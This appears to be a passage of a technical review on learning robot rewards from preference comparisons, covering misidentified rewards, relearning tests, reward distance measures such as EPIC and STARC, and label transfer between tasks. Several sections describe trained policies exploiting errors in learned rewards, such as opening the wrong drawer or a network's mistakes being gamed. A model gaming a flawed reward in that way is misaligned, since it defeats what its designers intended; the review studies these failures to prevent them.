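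The effect of labelling errors is harder to reconcile with theory. In theory, given unlimited data, a judge who errs exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes reveals more than a perfect judge. Tien and colleagues simulated such a judge, who mislabelled just under 3% of the pairs. The resulting policies were far worse than those trained with perfect labels, although held-out accuracy was as high or higher, and adding more comparisons from this judge made them worse still. When a different simulated judge skipped any pair in which both trajectories were bad, held-out accuracy again stayed high while the policies got much worse. This second judge gave no wrong answers, so the policies probably got worse because the network was trained on fewer comparisons of bad behaviour.

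These results all come from simulated judges, and the failure doesn't always occur. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, 780 comparisons produced a misidentified reward, but with 7,140 or more, the learned reward roughly agreed with the true one. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the task's simplicity: the true reward is little more than forward speed, which the network receives directly.

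### The relearning test

A reward learned for HalfCheetah can also fail when it is used to train a new policy. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) point out that most studies score the policy trained alongside the reward model, which they call the sampler because its behaviour supplies the clips for comparison. In their relearning test, they freeze the finished reward model, train a new policy on it from scratch, and score that policy by the true reward. Borja Ibarz and colleagues had run the same kind of test on Atari games in 2018, but gave it only half a page in a longer paper.

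A sampler can do well with a reward that would not successfully train a new policy. The sampler learns the basics from early versions of the reward, which were fitted to clumsy behaviour, so later versions only have to improve on what it can already do. A new policy also starts out clumsy, but it has only the final version to learn from.

McKinney and colleagues trained reward models for HalfCheetah on 2,000 comparisons of short clips, collected over 50 rounds. A program answered the comparisons at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model and the true reward. They varied how long the sampler, the policy that generated the clips, trained between rounds, for a total of one million to eight million steps, without changing the number of comparisons. They ran each setting ten times and trained five new policies on each learned reward. Longer sampler training produced better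 samplers but worse new policies.

The range of running in the clips may explain this. With one million steps, the clips ranged from poor running to good, but with eight million, most showed good running because the sampler soon ran well. McKinney and colleagues hypothesise that the reward model then fitted the differences among good runs and learned little about how to get from bad running to good, which a new policy needs. This would also fit the milder result of Tien and colleagues on the same runner. They also trained new policies from scratch, but their reward model learned from recordings deliberately spread from expert to random. The two studies differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't test the hypothesis.

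In a small grid world of 100 cells, training the sampler for longer did not cause this harm, and new policies did slightly better than the samplers. The researchers suspect that in such a small world, the sampler either finds the best policy in every round or never explores enough to learn anything.

A user who needs only one policy in one setting can keep the sampler and discard the reward. McKinney and colleagues argue that this is a way of learning a policy, not a reward. It also leaves no reward to transfer. If a reward can't train a second policy in the environment where people made their judgements, there is little reason to expect it to train one in another environment.

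### Newer tests on robots

In 2026, several groups looked for failures of this kind with larger models and on physical robots. In one result, the policy went wrong without doing anything unfamiliar, which complicates the account so far. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained policies to open a drawer, using scores from a frozen copy of Robometer, a general-purpose model that scores video of a robot against a written instruction. Over five simulated runs, the success rate rose by 10 percentage points from 17%, but the rate at which the robot opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 11 points from 14%. Training on the simulator's own signal of task completion raised success by 14 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged.

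The researchers then ran the simulator-trained policies on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials for each type of reward. Training on Robometer's scores raised the success rate from 11% to 18%, but it also raised the rate of the same kind of failure from 8% to 24%.

Their explanation starts from a standard result. If training maximises the reward minus a penalty for departing from the initial policy π₀, the best new policy π produces each trajectory τ with a probability

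π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) exp(R(τ)/β),

where R(τ) is its score and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose 17% of attempts succeed, 14% fail in a way that looks like success, and 69% get nowhere. If the first two kinds score high enough to double their weight relative to the third, the weights become 34, 28 and 69. Divided by their sum, these give 26% successes and 21% plausible-looking failures. Both have grown at the expense of the attempts that got nowhere, and this happens even if successes score somewhat higher than the plausible failures.

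This problem shows up in neither held-out accuracy nor the rising success rate. Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure in 85% of pairs, but above a failure of this kind in only 54%, barely better than chance. The overall figure stayed high because many of the failed attempts made no progress, so they were easy to score low.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) deliberately included a misleading cue in the training data. A simulated arm had to handle the larger of two cubes, which always had the same colour within a task during training, such as red for picking up. A program labelled each pair in favour of the larger cube. In the pulling task, a reward model that used camera images ranked every unseen pair correctly. When the researchers swapped the colours, it ranked only 5% correctly,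 so it had learned to rely almost entirely on colour rather than size. For picking up, accuracy fell from 83% to 17%. The drop was smaller, from 98% to 54%, when the model used numerical positions and sizes instead of images. Swapping colours changes the scene rather than the policy, but it exposes the same fault, because the model relied on an input that accompanied the true cause in training.

A network can also rank whole trajectories well without giving useful scores for single steps. In *Event2Reward* (2026), one part of a network compares trajectories and another estimates progress at each moment. The comparing part picked out the successful trajectory in about 96% of unseen pairs. Reinforcement learning used the progress estimates, and its average area under the evaluation curve on four tasks was 19.4% when the network had also trained on comparisons and 36.7% when it had trained on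 relations between moments of progress instead. This is weaker evidence than the drawer experiment because the comparing part never supplied the reward itself.

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports similarly suggestive results from a physical robot. On four tasks, including plating toast and folding shorts, policies trained with a reward from one overall preference per pair succeeded 33% to 34% of the time on average, compared with 31% for plain imitation of demonstrations. The paper's own method, which learns several dimensions of reward, succeeded 75% of the time. Some of that gap comes from a task in which only this method let the operator choose which bowl a cube went into, but the gap is about as large without that task. The success rates alone can't show whether the single reward was misidentified or had too little information.

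### More varied behaviour

If the problem comes from behaviour that nobody judged, having people judge more kinds of behaviour should help. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that robot datasets contain too few failures because researchers who train robots by imitation filter them out. They compared three general-purpose reward models with the judgements of people who had watched real robots. The models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs the same way people did for picking and placing, but only 52% to 62% for using tools.

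The researchers then gave one of the models examples of failure in its prompt. Written descriptions barely helped. Videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and videos with a score for every moment improved it by about 10% on pouring and tool use. The team did not train policies on the improved scores, so these results only show better prediction of judgements. Given the results on reaching and feeding, better prediction alone is not strong evidence of better training.

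More comparisons of the same kind help little. When Hwang and colleagues increased the number from 200 to 2,000 per task, ordinary reward models hardly improved on swapped colours, because every added pair contained the same false clue. They also trained a single image-based model on four tasks, in two of which the larger cube was blue. This variety helped, and the model's accuracy on swapped colours in the pulling task was 59%, compared with 5% for the model trained on that task alone.

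The best evidence for wide coverage with real people's labels comes from navigation. In *CHOP*, Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2026) started from recordings of robots moving among people and obstacles. For each camera view, they drew the path the robot had taken and three alternatives that the recordings did not show: one turned to the left, one to the right, and one towards the side an annotator had recommended. Eight annotators judged which paths were safer or more appropriate, producing 1.1 million comparisons.

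A reward model fitted to these comparisons predicted 83% of held-out ones, a lower share than any of the misidentified rewards predicted in the reaching, feeding and scratching tasks. The team froze it and used it to retrain three existing navigation policies. On recorded scenes, the retrained policies had 53% fewer near-collisions on average than the same policies trained on the recorded paths. The team measured near-collisions with a laser scanner whose readings neither the policies nor the reward model received. On a real four-legged robot, success rose from 20% to 56% over 45 trials. A policy trained to imitate the path that won the most comparisons succeeded 49% of the time, so most of the gain came from the judgements themselves, and using them as a reward added only three successes.

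### Staying close to known behaviour

Seneviratne and colleagues also penalised the policy for straying from its original version, in proportion to the squared distance between the two planned paths. Tien and colleagues had tried a penalty with the same purpose, but it made the problem worse. They trained a second network to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the recorded behaviour, and subtracted its estimate of the difference from the reward. The policy then exploited that network's errors as well.

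The distance between two paths is a plain formula with no such errors to exploit, which may be why the navigation penalty did better. The navigation policies were also already competent, and each had to plan only a short path from a single view. A policy trained from scratch has no good behaviour to stay close to. A penalty also wouldn't prevent the failure that Luo and colleagues describe, because their formula already includes one. If the initial policy already produces a failure and the reward model overrates it, the penalty slows the growth of that failure but doesn't reverse it.

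### Asking again during training

Christiano et al. and Cabi et al. removed false high scores by collecting new judgements as the policy changed, but this wasn't enough in the three tasks Tien et al. studied. Tien et al. took ten trajectories from the latest policy, had the program compare them with each other and with the old recordings, updated the reward and the policy, and repeated this 50 times. The reward's held-out error stayed very low, but the policy still behaved poorly. They call the experiment preliminary. One possible reason for the result is that each round corrects the reward only for behaviour close to the latest policy's, so the updated policy can still get false high scores by behaving differently.

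Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, had more success with a drone that learned to fly continuous loops. They collected new comparisons throughout training and used five reward models instead of one. A third of the comparisons were between pairs on which the five models disagreed most. The policy also received a random bonus for visiting states the models disagreed about, so that the next round of comparisons would cover them. With 1,000 computed comparisons, the drone reached 88% of the score of a policy trained on a hand-written reward, compared with 55% for a standard method.

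These scores are averages of three runs that varied widely. The bonus lowered the score unless the researchers also reset the worst of the five models before each update. The scores come from policies trained alongside the reward, so they don't show that the final reward would pass a relearning test.

The team repeated the training with 1,000 comparisons made by one person, and a real drone flew the resulting loops. This person had written the reward formula used to compute the labels, but agreed with it on only 61% of the pairs where they had a preference. Computed labels are therefore a doubtful substitute for human judgements, even those of the person who wrote the formula.

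### Averaging several reward models

McKinney and colleagues tested an ensemble, a set of reward models trained on the same task, in a 400-cell grid divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap. The true reward favoured staying in the inner room, so samplers seldom visited the outer room and the 2,500 computed comparisons contained little information about it. With a single reward model, some new policies did much better than their samplers, but nearly as many did much worse, earning almost no reward. With the average of five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as its sampler.

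A rough calculation shows why averaging can work. If a reward model gives each of the roughly 200 outer cells a random score with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4, each cell has about a 0.6% chance of scoring above 10, which is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The outer room therefore probably contains at least one such cell, and one is enough to draw a policy away. Averaging five independent models reduces the standard deviation to 4/√5, or about 1.8, so a score above 10 is 5.6 standard deviations above the mean and practically never occurs.

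The calculation holds only if the networks' errors are independent. Five networks trained on the feeding data would probably all learn that the score rises with y, because they would all see spoons approaching from the front, and their average would still send the spoon behind the head. Tian and colleagues make a related argument against using uncertainty estimates in place of data on failures. They argue that it is extremely hard to determine from successes alone how often a model mistakes a failure for a success.

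### Better questions and stated reasons

Sometimes a learner has only a fixed set of recordings because collecting new behaviour is too expensive or dangerous. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid tasks to study this case in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. In some of them, the agent carries a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and calms when it stops. If the recorded agents mostly walk straight to the goal and stop there, still water predicts success. The learned reward can then favour still water, so a policy can earn it by standing still anywhere. The researchers limited poor trajectories to a tenth of the recordings to imitate settings where failures are expensive.

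Their method, IMPEC, uses half of its questions on random pairs, or two thirds in the harder tasks, and the rest to sort trajectories into one ranking. At each step it picks the trajectory whose place in the ranking would reveal most about the reward, then places it by comparing it with trajectories already ranked. Each placement also settles other comparisons, because a trajectory that beats the tenth also beats everything below it. A full ranking of 30 trajectories without ties settles 435 pairs, and placing each new trajectory takes at most about five questions if every answer halves the remaining range.

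IMPEC had the higher average return in five of the six tasks, but with five runs per task the advantage was clear in only one. In a larger test with 25 runs per method, two runs failed with IMPEC and six with random questions. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Choosing informative pairs without ranking them also led to six failures. Random questions needed 1,500 comparisons to give results as consistent as IMPEC's with 300. The method may work less well with people than with the simulated judge, which made few errors, because one wrong answer puts a trajectory in the wrong place and the method then derives a series of wrong labels from it.

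Hwang and colleagues address the false clue by asking for a reason with each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space where the network represents trajectories. The program splits each trajectory's representation into a part along that direction and a remainder, and fits the comparison with the first part alone. A stricter version also pushes the remainders of the two trajectories towards equal reward. Colour can then explain the choice only if the network's representation mixes it with size.

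In the image-based test with four tasks, this raised accuracy on swapped colours to between 96% and 100%. Policies trained on these rewards also succeeded more often with swapped colours than policies trained on ordinary rewards. Much of the benefit remained when only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons. In that case, with positions and sizes as inputs, accuracy for picking up was 78%, compared with 54% without reasons. But a program wrote the reasons and always named the true cause. People may give vague or wrong reasons, and the team has not yet tested the method with human reasons or on a physical robot.

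## How can a learned reward be checked before a robot is trained on it?

Tien and colleagues trained policies on their learned rewards for a million steps to discover that the rewards were misidentified, and the relearning test also requires training. Training on a physical robot is slow and can be dangerous. If the policy turns out badly, either the reward or the reinforcement learning may be at fault. A policy can also do well even though the reward is wrong. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A first but puts C above B. The robot correctly goes to A until something blocks the way, and then it goes to C, the worst of the three. The paper therefore proposes measuring how far the learned reward is from the true one, without training a policy.

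### Why the raw numbers mislead

Subtracting the true reward from the learned one doesn't show whether they train the same behaviour. Suppose the true reward is 10 for a cup on the coaster and 6 for a cup on bare wood. A learned reward of 100 and 60 is wrong by 90 and 54, yet it trains the same behaviour, because multiplying a reward by a positive number keeps all returns in the same order. If the true values were 0.02 and 0.01 and the learned ones 0.01 and 0.02, each error would be only 0.01, but the robot would choose the wood every time. Potential shaping can also change every number without changing the best policy. A useful distance between rewards should be zero when they differ only by positive scaling, potential shaping or both.

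### The EPIC distance

The measure that Gleave and colleagues designed is called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It starts by putting each reward into a canonical form, which removes any shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here E is an average over states S and S′ and an action A, all drawn independently. The formula adjusts the reward for a step from s to s′ by the average reward for leaving s and for leaving s′. Shaping that raises the reward for entering s′ lowers the average reward for leaving it by a matching amount, so the two changes cancel.

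For example, suppose state X has a potential of 10, state Y has a potential of 0, and the reward consists only of shaping, with γ = 0.9. The step from X to Y earns 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10. If both states are equally likely to be drawn, the average reward is 4.5 for leaving Y, −5.5 for leaving X, and −0.5 overall. The canonical reward for the step is −10 + 0.9 × 4.5 + 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0, as it should be for a reward that is only shaping.

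The next step is to compute the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a set of transitions, which removes differences of scale. The distance is then

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, a correlation of 0.5 gives √0.25 = 0.5, a correlation of 0 (unrelated rewards) gives about 0.71, and a correlation of −1 gives the maximum of 1.

Gleave and colleagues proved that the loss from optimising the wrong reward is at most

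16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ is the overall size of the true reward. K is the largest factor by which the best policy for either reward makes some transition more often than it occurs in the set. The bound holds under any dynamics, provided the set includes every transition those policies make. It is usually too loose to predict an actual loss. With 100 states, four actions and a set that covers every transition equally, K can be as high as 40,000.

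EPIC can reveal differences between rewards that training in one environment would miss. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards in a nine-cell grid that have the same best policy when every move succeeds. When the agent can slip, the best policy for one of them takes a detour to stay away from a cliff. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

### Testing EPIC in an unseen maze

Gleave and colleagues then tested whether the distance predicts transfer. In their simulated maze, a point must get round a wall to reach a goal. They learned four rewards in one maze and trained new policies on each, both in that maze and in another with the wall moved. Policies trained in the original maze run into the moved wall. A program that knew the true reward generated all the training data.

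| Reward | EPIC distance from the true reward | True return, original maze | True return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from numerical labels | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, state only | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, state and action | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

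The returns are averages of nine runs, and values closer to zero are better. EPIC clearly separated the two rewards that transferred from the two that didn't, but it did not predict which of the two good ones would do better in the new maze. Four learned rewards is also a small sample. The demonstration-based rewards had also failed in the original maze, although the policies trained alongside them did well there, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. McKinney and colleagues later found the same gap with rewards learned from comparisons.

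The EPIC distance depends on which transitions are in the set. The distances in the table come from a mixture of random and expert movements. Gleave and colleagues also built a reward called Mirage, which matches the true one except for a larger bonus at a false goal behind the wall. Random movements seldom reach the false goal and expert ones almost never do, so the distance was 0.017 on random movements alone and practically zero on expert movements alone. On the mixture it was 0.40, and policies trained on Mirage failed in both mazes. EPIC can therefore miss an error like the one that sent the spoon behind the patient's head if the set contains no movements there.

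A newer test was less encouraging because EPIC distance did not predict how well the trained policies scored. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) used language models to write reward formulas for 14 simulated robot tasks and measured each formula's EPIC distance from the reward supplied with the task. The average distances were between about 0.2 and 0.45, compared with 0.65 to 0.74 for random rewards. The rank correlation between distance and policy score was −0.08 on ten manipulation tasks and +0.08 on the other four. One possible reason is that the transitions used to measure distance came only from competent policies, although Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage. Another is that training was short, so a formula that is easy to learn from can beat one that is closer to the supplied reward.

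### DARD and impossible transitions

Because EPIC's canonical form draws S and S′ independently, it includes steps that cannot happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A reward model's training data contains nothing like this, so the model's score for such a step is arbitrary. The paper's alternative, DARD, uses a model of the dynamics to draw next states that the robot could reach, or nearly reach.

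*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* tested two measures of the distance between rewards, EPIC and DARD, on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. The reward models were trained on labels computed from the true reward. Policies trained with a model fitted to numerical labels had an average return of 82.3, about the same as the 82.4 achieved with the true reward. Those trained with a model fitted to comparisons reached only 32.8. On random movements, EPIC wrongly placed the comparison-based model closer to the true reward (0.165, against 0.182 for the model fitted to numerical labels). DARD ordered them correctly (0.064 against 0.050), but such a small gap hardly suggests that one of the two models fails. DARD also works poorly when time steps are short and the reward changes smoothly, as a reward based on distance to a goal does. All the reachable next states then have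 nearly the same reward, and noise in the reward model dominates the comparison.

Whether DARD's narrower comparison is an advantage depends on whether the steps the robot can take will change. Wulfe and colleagues built a reward that equals a shaped version of the true one for possible steps and is random noise for impossible ones. Its DARD distance from the true reward was 0 and its EPIC distance on random movements was 0.53, and the arm trained well with this reward. If a repair or a new motor later made some of the impossible steps possible, the EPIC distance would have been the better warning.

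### STARC and the two-sided bound

Neither distance removes S′-redistribution, which moves reward among an action's possible outcomes without changing the average. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, introduced a family of distances that does. One version replaces each reward with

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s),

where S′ is the next state under the actual dynamics and V is the average return under some fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random. The result is how much better an action is than that policy's average. After rescaling both rewards to the same size, one measures the distance between them. It is zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order.

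The arm with the crossed wires shows how this depends on the dynamics. With the original wiring, "left" returns 10 and "right" returns 6 under both the true and the learned reward. Subtracting 8, the average return of a random choice, leaves +2 and −2 under both rewards, so the STARC distance is zero. With crossed wires, the true returns are 6 and 10, and the learned returns are 16 and 0. Subtracting the average, which is still 8 for both, leaves −2 and +2 for the true reward and +8 and −8 for the learned one. After rescaling, these are exact opposites, so the distance is at its maximum. EPIC would give a distance of about 0.21 even on steps recorded with the original wiring, if each possible state and step counts equally.

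STARC distances bound the worst-case loss from both sides. Let J be a policy's expected return under the true reward, and suppose the learned reward rates policy π₂ at least as high as π₁. Then

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × (J_max − J_min) × d,

where d is the distance, J_max and J_min are the best and worst possible values of J, and U is a constant for the environment. There is also always some such pair of policies for which the loss is at least L × (J_max − J_min) × d, with another positive constant L. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. No distance that ignores the dynamics can have such a lower bound in every environment. If actions have no effect, for instance, all policies do equally well and even a completely wrong reward costs nothing.

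In random environments with 32 states, the correlation between the distance separating two rewards and the loss, over 49,152 pairs, was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. On the Reacher arm, sampling made the STARC estimates much too large. The estimate was 0.90 for a shaped copy of the true reward, whose real distance is zero, and 1.71 for the true reward's negative. The estimates still put the test rewards in the expected order, so they can rank candidates, but they are too inaccurate to show whether any candidate is good enough.

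Estimating V also takes a lot of computation. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) argue in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that it can take about as much as the policy training these distances are meant to avoid. Checking whether a reward will work on a slippery table also requires being able to sample what happens on that table. EPIC doesn't need a model of the environment's dynamics, which makes it easier to use when the new environment is unknown.

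### No true reward for a real user

All three distances compare the learned reward with a true reward, which nobody has for a real user. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is rarely possible outside benchmarks and suggest two substitutes. The first is to fit a stand-in reward to a much larger set of human judgements and compare the learned reward with that. The learned reward's distance from the true reward is then at most its distance from the stand-in plus the stand-in's distance from the true reward, but for a real user that second distance is unknown. The other substitute is to train several rewards with different methods or data and trust the largest group that agree. Like averaging, this fails if the rewards share a fault.

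Even the reward supplied with a benchmark may not express what its designers wanted. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, simulated humanoids earned high rewards on walking and crawling tasks by hopping backwards or rocking in place.

### Comparing with a person's ranking

A person who can't write down a reward can still rank trajectories. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, compare that ranking with the one the reward implies. If there are no ties, their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is

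(P − Q) / (P + Q),

where P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree and Q the number on which they disagree. In their example, a car's return is 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Driving with a 10% risk of a crash then has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, whereas most people would prefer to stay parked. The rankings agree on five of the six pairs, and the coefficient is 4/6, or 0.67. Shaping doesn't affect it in tasks that never end, if the trajectories in each pair start in the same way.

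Without ties, this measure equals twice the held-out accuracy minus one. Tien and colleagues' misidentified reward for reaching, with an accuracy of 96.6%, would still score 0.93. The choice of trajectories therefore matters more than the formula. Muslimani and colleagues recommend collecting them from policies partly trained on different rewards, which adds behaviour that a single policy would not produce. The drawer experiment suggests also including failures that look like success.

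*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the coefficient with human judgements. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of clips of a simulated spacecraft landing, and 11 practitioners then adjusted the eight weights of a reward formula to match the researcher's preferences. Six of the practitioners saw the coefficient, and policies trained on their formulas landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The groups were small and the results within them varied widely. The practitioners were also tuning a formula with known terms, which is easier to correct than a neural network.

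### Looking inside the reward model

Another approach is to find out what a reward model responds to. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used saliency maps, which show how strongly the reward changes with each pixel, and occlusion maps, which show how it changes when part of the image is blurred. They then tested their guesses on hand-edited images. They had trained their reward models on the true rewards of expert play, without human labels.

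In one grid, the agent earned a reward of 1 for covering a goal block and 0 otherwise. The saliency map suggested that the reward model had instead learned to give 0 if a goal block was visible after the move and 1 if not. The edited images supported this. The model gave nearly 1 when the goal was removed, although the agent had reached nothing, and nearly 0 when there were two goals and the agent reached one.

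Yet policies trained on this reward did almost as well as those trained on the true one, even in a new grid with two goals. The wrong rule would matter only if, for example, the agent could find an object that made the goals disappear. In the video game Seaquest, the reward model relied mainly on the score display. Hiding the display made the model's output much noisier, but a policy trained on that output reached 58% of the return of a policy trained on the true reward. With the display visible, the figure was 41%. Saliency maps show what a reward depends on, but not whether that dependence will harm the policy. Michaud and colleagues warn that a clean map can create a false sense of security.

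Maps of a learned reward can be hard to understand, partly because they highlight harmless changes such as shaping. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) therefore converted the reward into a simpler equivalent before displaying it, and found that the result was often much easier to understand.

People can also inspect whole stretches of behaviour. The method in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) shows a user part of a trajectory next to an alternative, with the average reward the model gives each. For the feeding robot, a useful pair would show the spoon stopping at the mouth in one trajectory and continuing behind the head in the other. The higher reward for the second would reveal the fault before training, but only if a person or a search program came up with that alternative.

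*Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026) automates part of this search for errors. A reward model scores generated videos of what a robot would do, and a second model, the auditor, estimates the risk that the score is too high. The auditor learns from cases in which a robot carried out the same actions, so the predicted score could be compared with the real outcome. The method uses observed results in place of the true reward, but it requires running the robot first, and the auditor may miss errors unlike those in its training cases.

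## Can judgements about old tasks reduce the judgements a new task needs?

Robots normally learn a reward from comparisons from scratch for each task. PEBBLE, a widely used method from 2021, needed up to 50,000 computer-generated comparisons for a single simulated task with a robot arm. At four seconds each, a person would need more than 55 hours to make that many. But some tasks share steps. To open either a drawer or a door, for example, the arm has to reach a handle, grip it and pull. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how some groups use such similarities by training large vision-language models to score progress on many tasks. A smaller-scale approach is to reuse comparisons from a few related tasks.

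### A reward model that adapts quickly

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, first train a reward model on comparisons from earlier tasks. Fitting one reward to all of them pooled together would work badly, because two tasks can demand opposite things, such as opening a window and closing it. They instead use MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which looks for a starting point from which a small correction suits any one of the earlier tasks. If ψ stands for the network's adjustable numbers and Lᵢ(ψ) for its error on the comparisons from task i, MAML minimises

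Σ Lᵢ(ψ − α∇Lᵢ(ψ)),

where the sum runs over the earlier tasks, ∇Lᵢ is the slope of the error and α sets the size of the correction. Only the error after the correction counts.

Suppose the reward has a single adjustable number w, the error is 5w² on task A and (w − 4)² on task B, and α is 0.1. Pooling the tasks gives w = 0.67. From there, one correction on A removes its error, but one correction on B leaves an error of 7.1. MAML gives w = 4, where B's error is already zero. A's error is 80 there, but its slope is steep enough that one correction removes all of it.

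On the new task, the robot starts practising with the pre-trained reward. At regular intervals the program requests a few comparisons, mostly of pairs on which three copies of the reward model disagree. It then resets the reward model to its pre-trained state, adapts it to all the answers so far, and continues training the policy. A version that kept updating the same network without the reset did better than PEBBLE but worse than the full method.

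Hejna and Sadigh pre-trained a reward model on ten tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and tested it on six others. The number of comparisons they allowed for each new task ranged from 200 for closing a window or a door to 2,500 for sweeping an object into a hole, a twentieth of PEBBLE's budgets. In five of the six tasks, the resulting policies matched those trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE learned nothing useful from so few comparisons. On three tasks, the policies did nearly as well with half as many comparisons.

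The twentyfold saving leaves out the comparisons used in pre-training. Each of the ten old tasks had 25 variations with 6,000 comparisons each, or 1.5 million in total. A program computed the labels for both the old and new tasks from their built-in rewards. The method saved an average of about 15,500 comparisons per new task, so if people had to label the old tasks too, it would reduce their total labelling only after about 97 new tasks. The method makes more sense when the old tasks already have reward formulas and only the new one needs human judgement.

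Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the method in *PrefO2O* with few enough comparisons for people to provide. They used 100 human comparisons for each of about three old tasks and another 100 for the new task, and the method did poorly throughout.

### Trials with people

Hejna and Sadigh also had a person answer the questions about the new task, but still computed the pre-training labels. The person was an expert who knew the method and the benchmarks. With 64 comparisons, the arm learned to close a window, which PEBBLE could not do at all, but each method had only two runs per task.

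Pre-training worked less well for closing a door, with 100 comparisons. The arm can shut the door by slamming into it, and PEBBLE made some progress that way. The pre-trained reward favoured grasping the handle first, and Hejna and Sadigh cite this task as one where pre-training hindered the reward model. A householder might well prefer that the arm use the handle, but the benchmark only checks whether the door is shut.

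People often saw no difference between the two options in the pairs that reward models disagreed on most, so the researchers let them skip questions and, in the window and door tasks, chose half of the pairs at random. In a simpler reaching task, four users gave 48 comparisons per policy, and all of them got better policies than they did with PEBBLE. The method performed well as long as a user agreed with the built-in reward at least 75% of the time. People may not always agree that often, and the person who judged the flights in Merk and colleagues' drone study did not.

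Hejna and Sadigh then moved policies from simulation to a real Franka arm. The new tasks differed from the old ones only in the position of the goal, and the labels were again computed rather than given by people. When reaching for a point, the arm stopped about 6 cm away on average, compared with 10 to 13 cm for PEBBLE. When pushing a block, it left the block an average of 5.6 cm from one goal and 18.8 cm from another, compared with 17.3 and 28.0 cm for PEBBLE. These are clear improvements, but all four averages were above the researchers' limits for success of 2.5 cm for reaching and 5 cm for pushing.

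None of these experiments used a new task very unlike the old ones. Hejna and Sadigh expect that, for such a task, training a reward from scratch would be better than adapting the old one.

### Copying labels by matching trajectories

Liu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *PEARL*, use no comparisons on the new task. They start from labelled trajectories of an old task and unlabelled ones of the new task, and work out which correspond. Measuring the distance between a drawer trajectory and a window trajectory directly would mean little, because the same numbers describe different objects. PEARL therefore compares distances within each task. It looks for the matching T that minimises

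Σ |d(xᵢ, xₖ) − d′(yⱼ, yₗ)|² Tᵢⱼ Tₖₗ,

where d is the distance between two old trajectories, d′ is the distance between two new ones, and Tᵢⱼ is the strength of the match between old trajectory xᵢ and new trajectory yⱼ. The minimum is called the Gromov-Wasserstein distance. A new pair then takes its label from a vote of the old pairs, in which closely matched pairs count most.

Suppose the old task has two skilled trajectories that are 1 apart and two aimless ones that are 3 apart, with a distance of 10 between the groups. If the new trajectories have the same distances, matching the skilled pair to the tighter new pair gives a mismatch of 0, while the opposite matching gives |1 − 3|² + |3 − 1|² = 8. PEARL would therefore label the tighter pair as better. But if the trajectories in each new pair are 2 apart, either matching gives a mismatch of 2. The distances then don't show which pair is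 skilled, and PEARL can label the wrong pair as better.

In the tests, PEARL used four trajectories from each old task, two good and two random, which make six comparisons. Across ten combinations of old and new task, an average of 75% of the copied labels were right, with a range of 63% to 87%. To handle the wrong labels, PEARL's reward model gives each step a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. Policies trained on this reward succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 71% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same copied labels. When the ordinary model was trained on correct labels for the new task, its policies succeeded 84% of the time. A program computed all the original labels.

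These results depend on recordings that a truly new task would lack. For the four Meta-World targets, the unlabelled trajectories came from PEBBLE agents that had already practised the target task with 2,000 to 8,000 computed labels. The other two targets used recordings of human operators with different levels of skill, which is more realistic. The copied labels were right 70% of the time for one of these two targets and 63% for the other.

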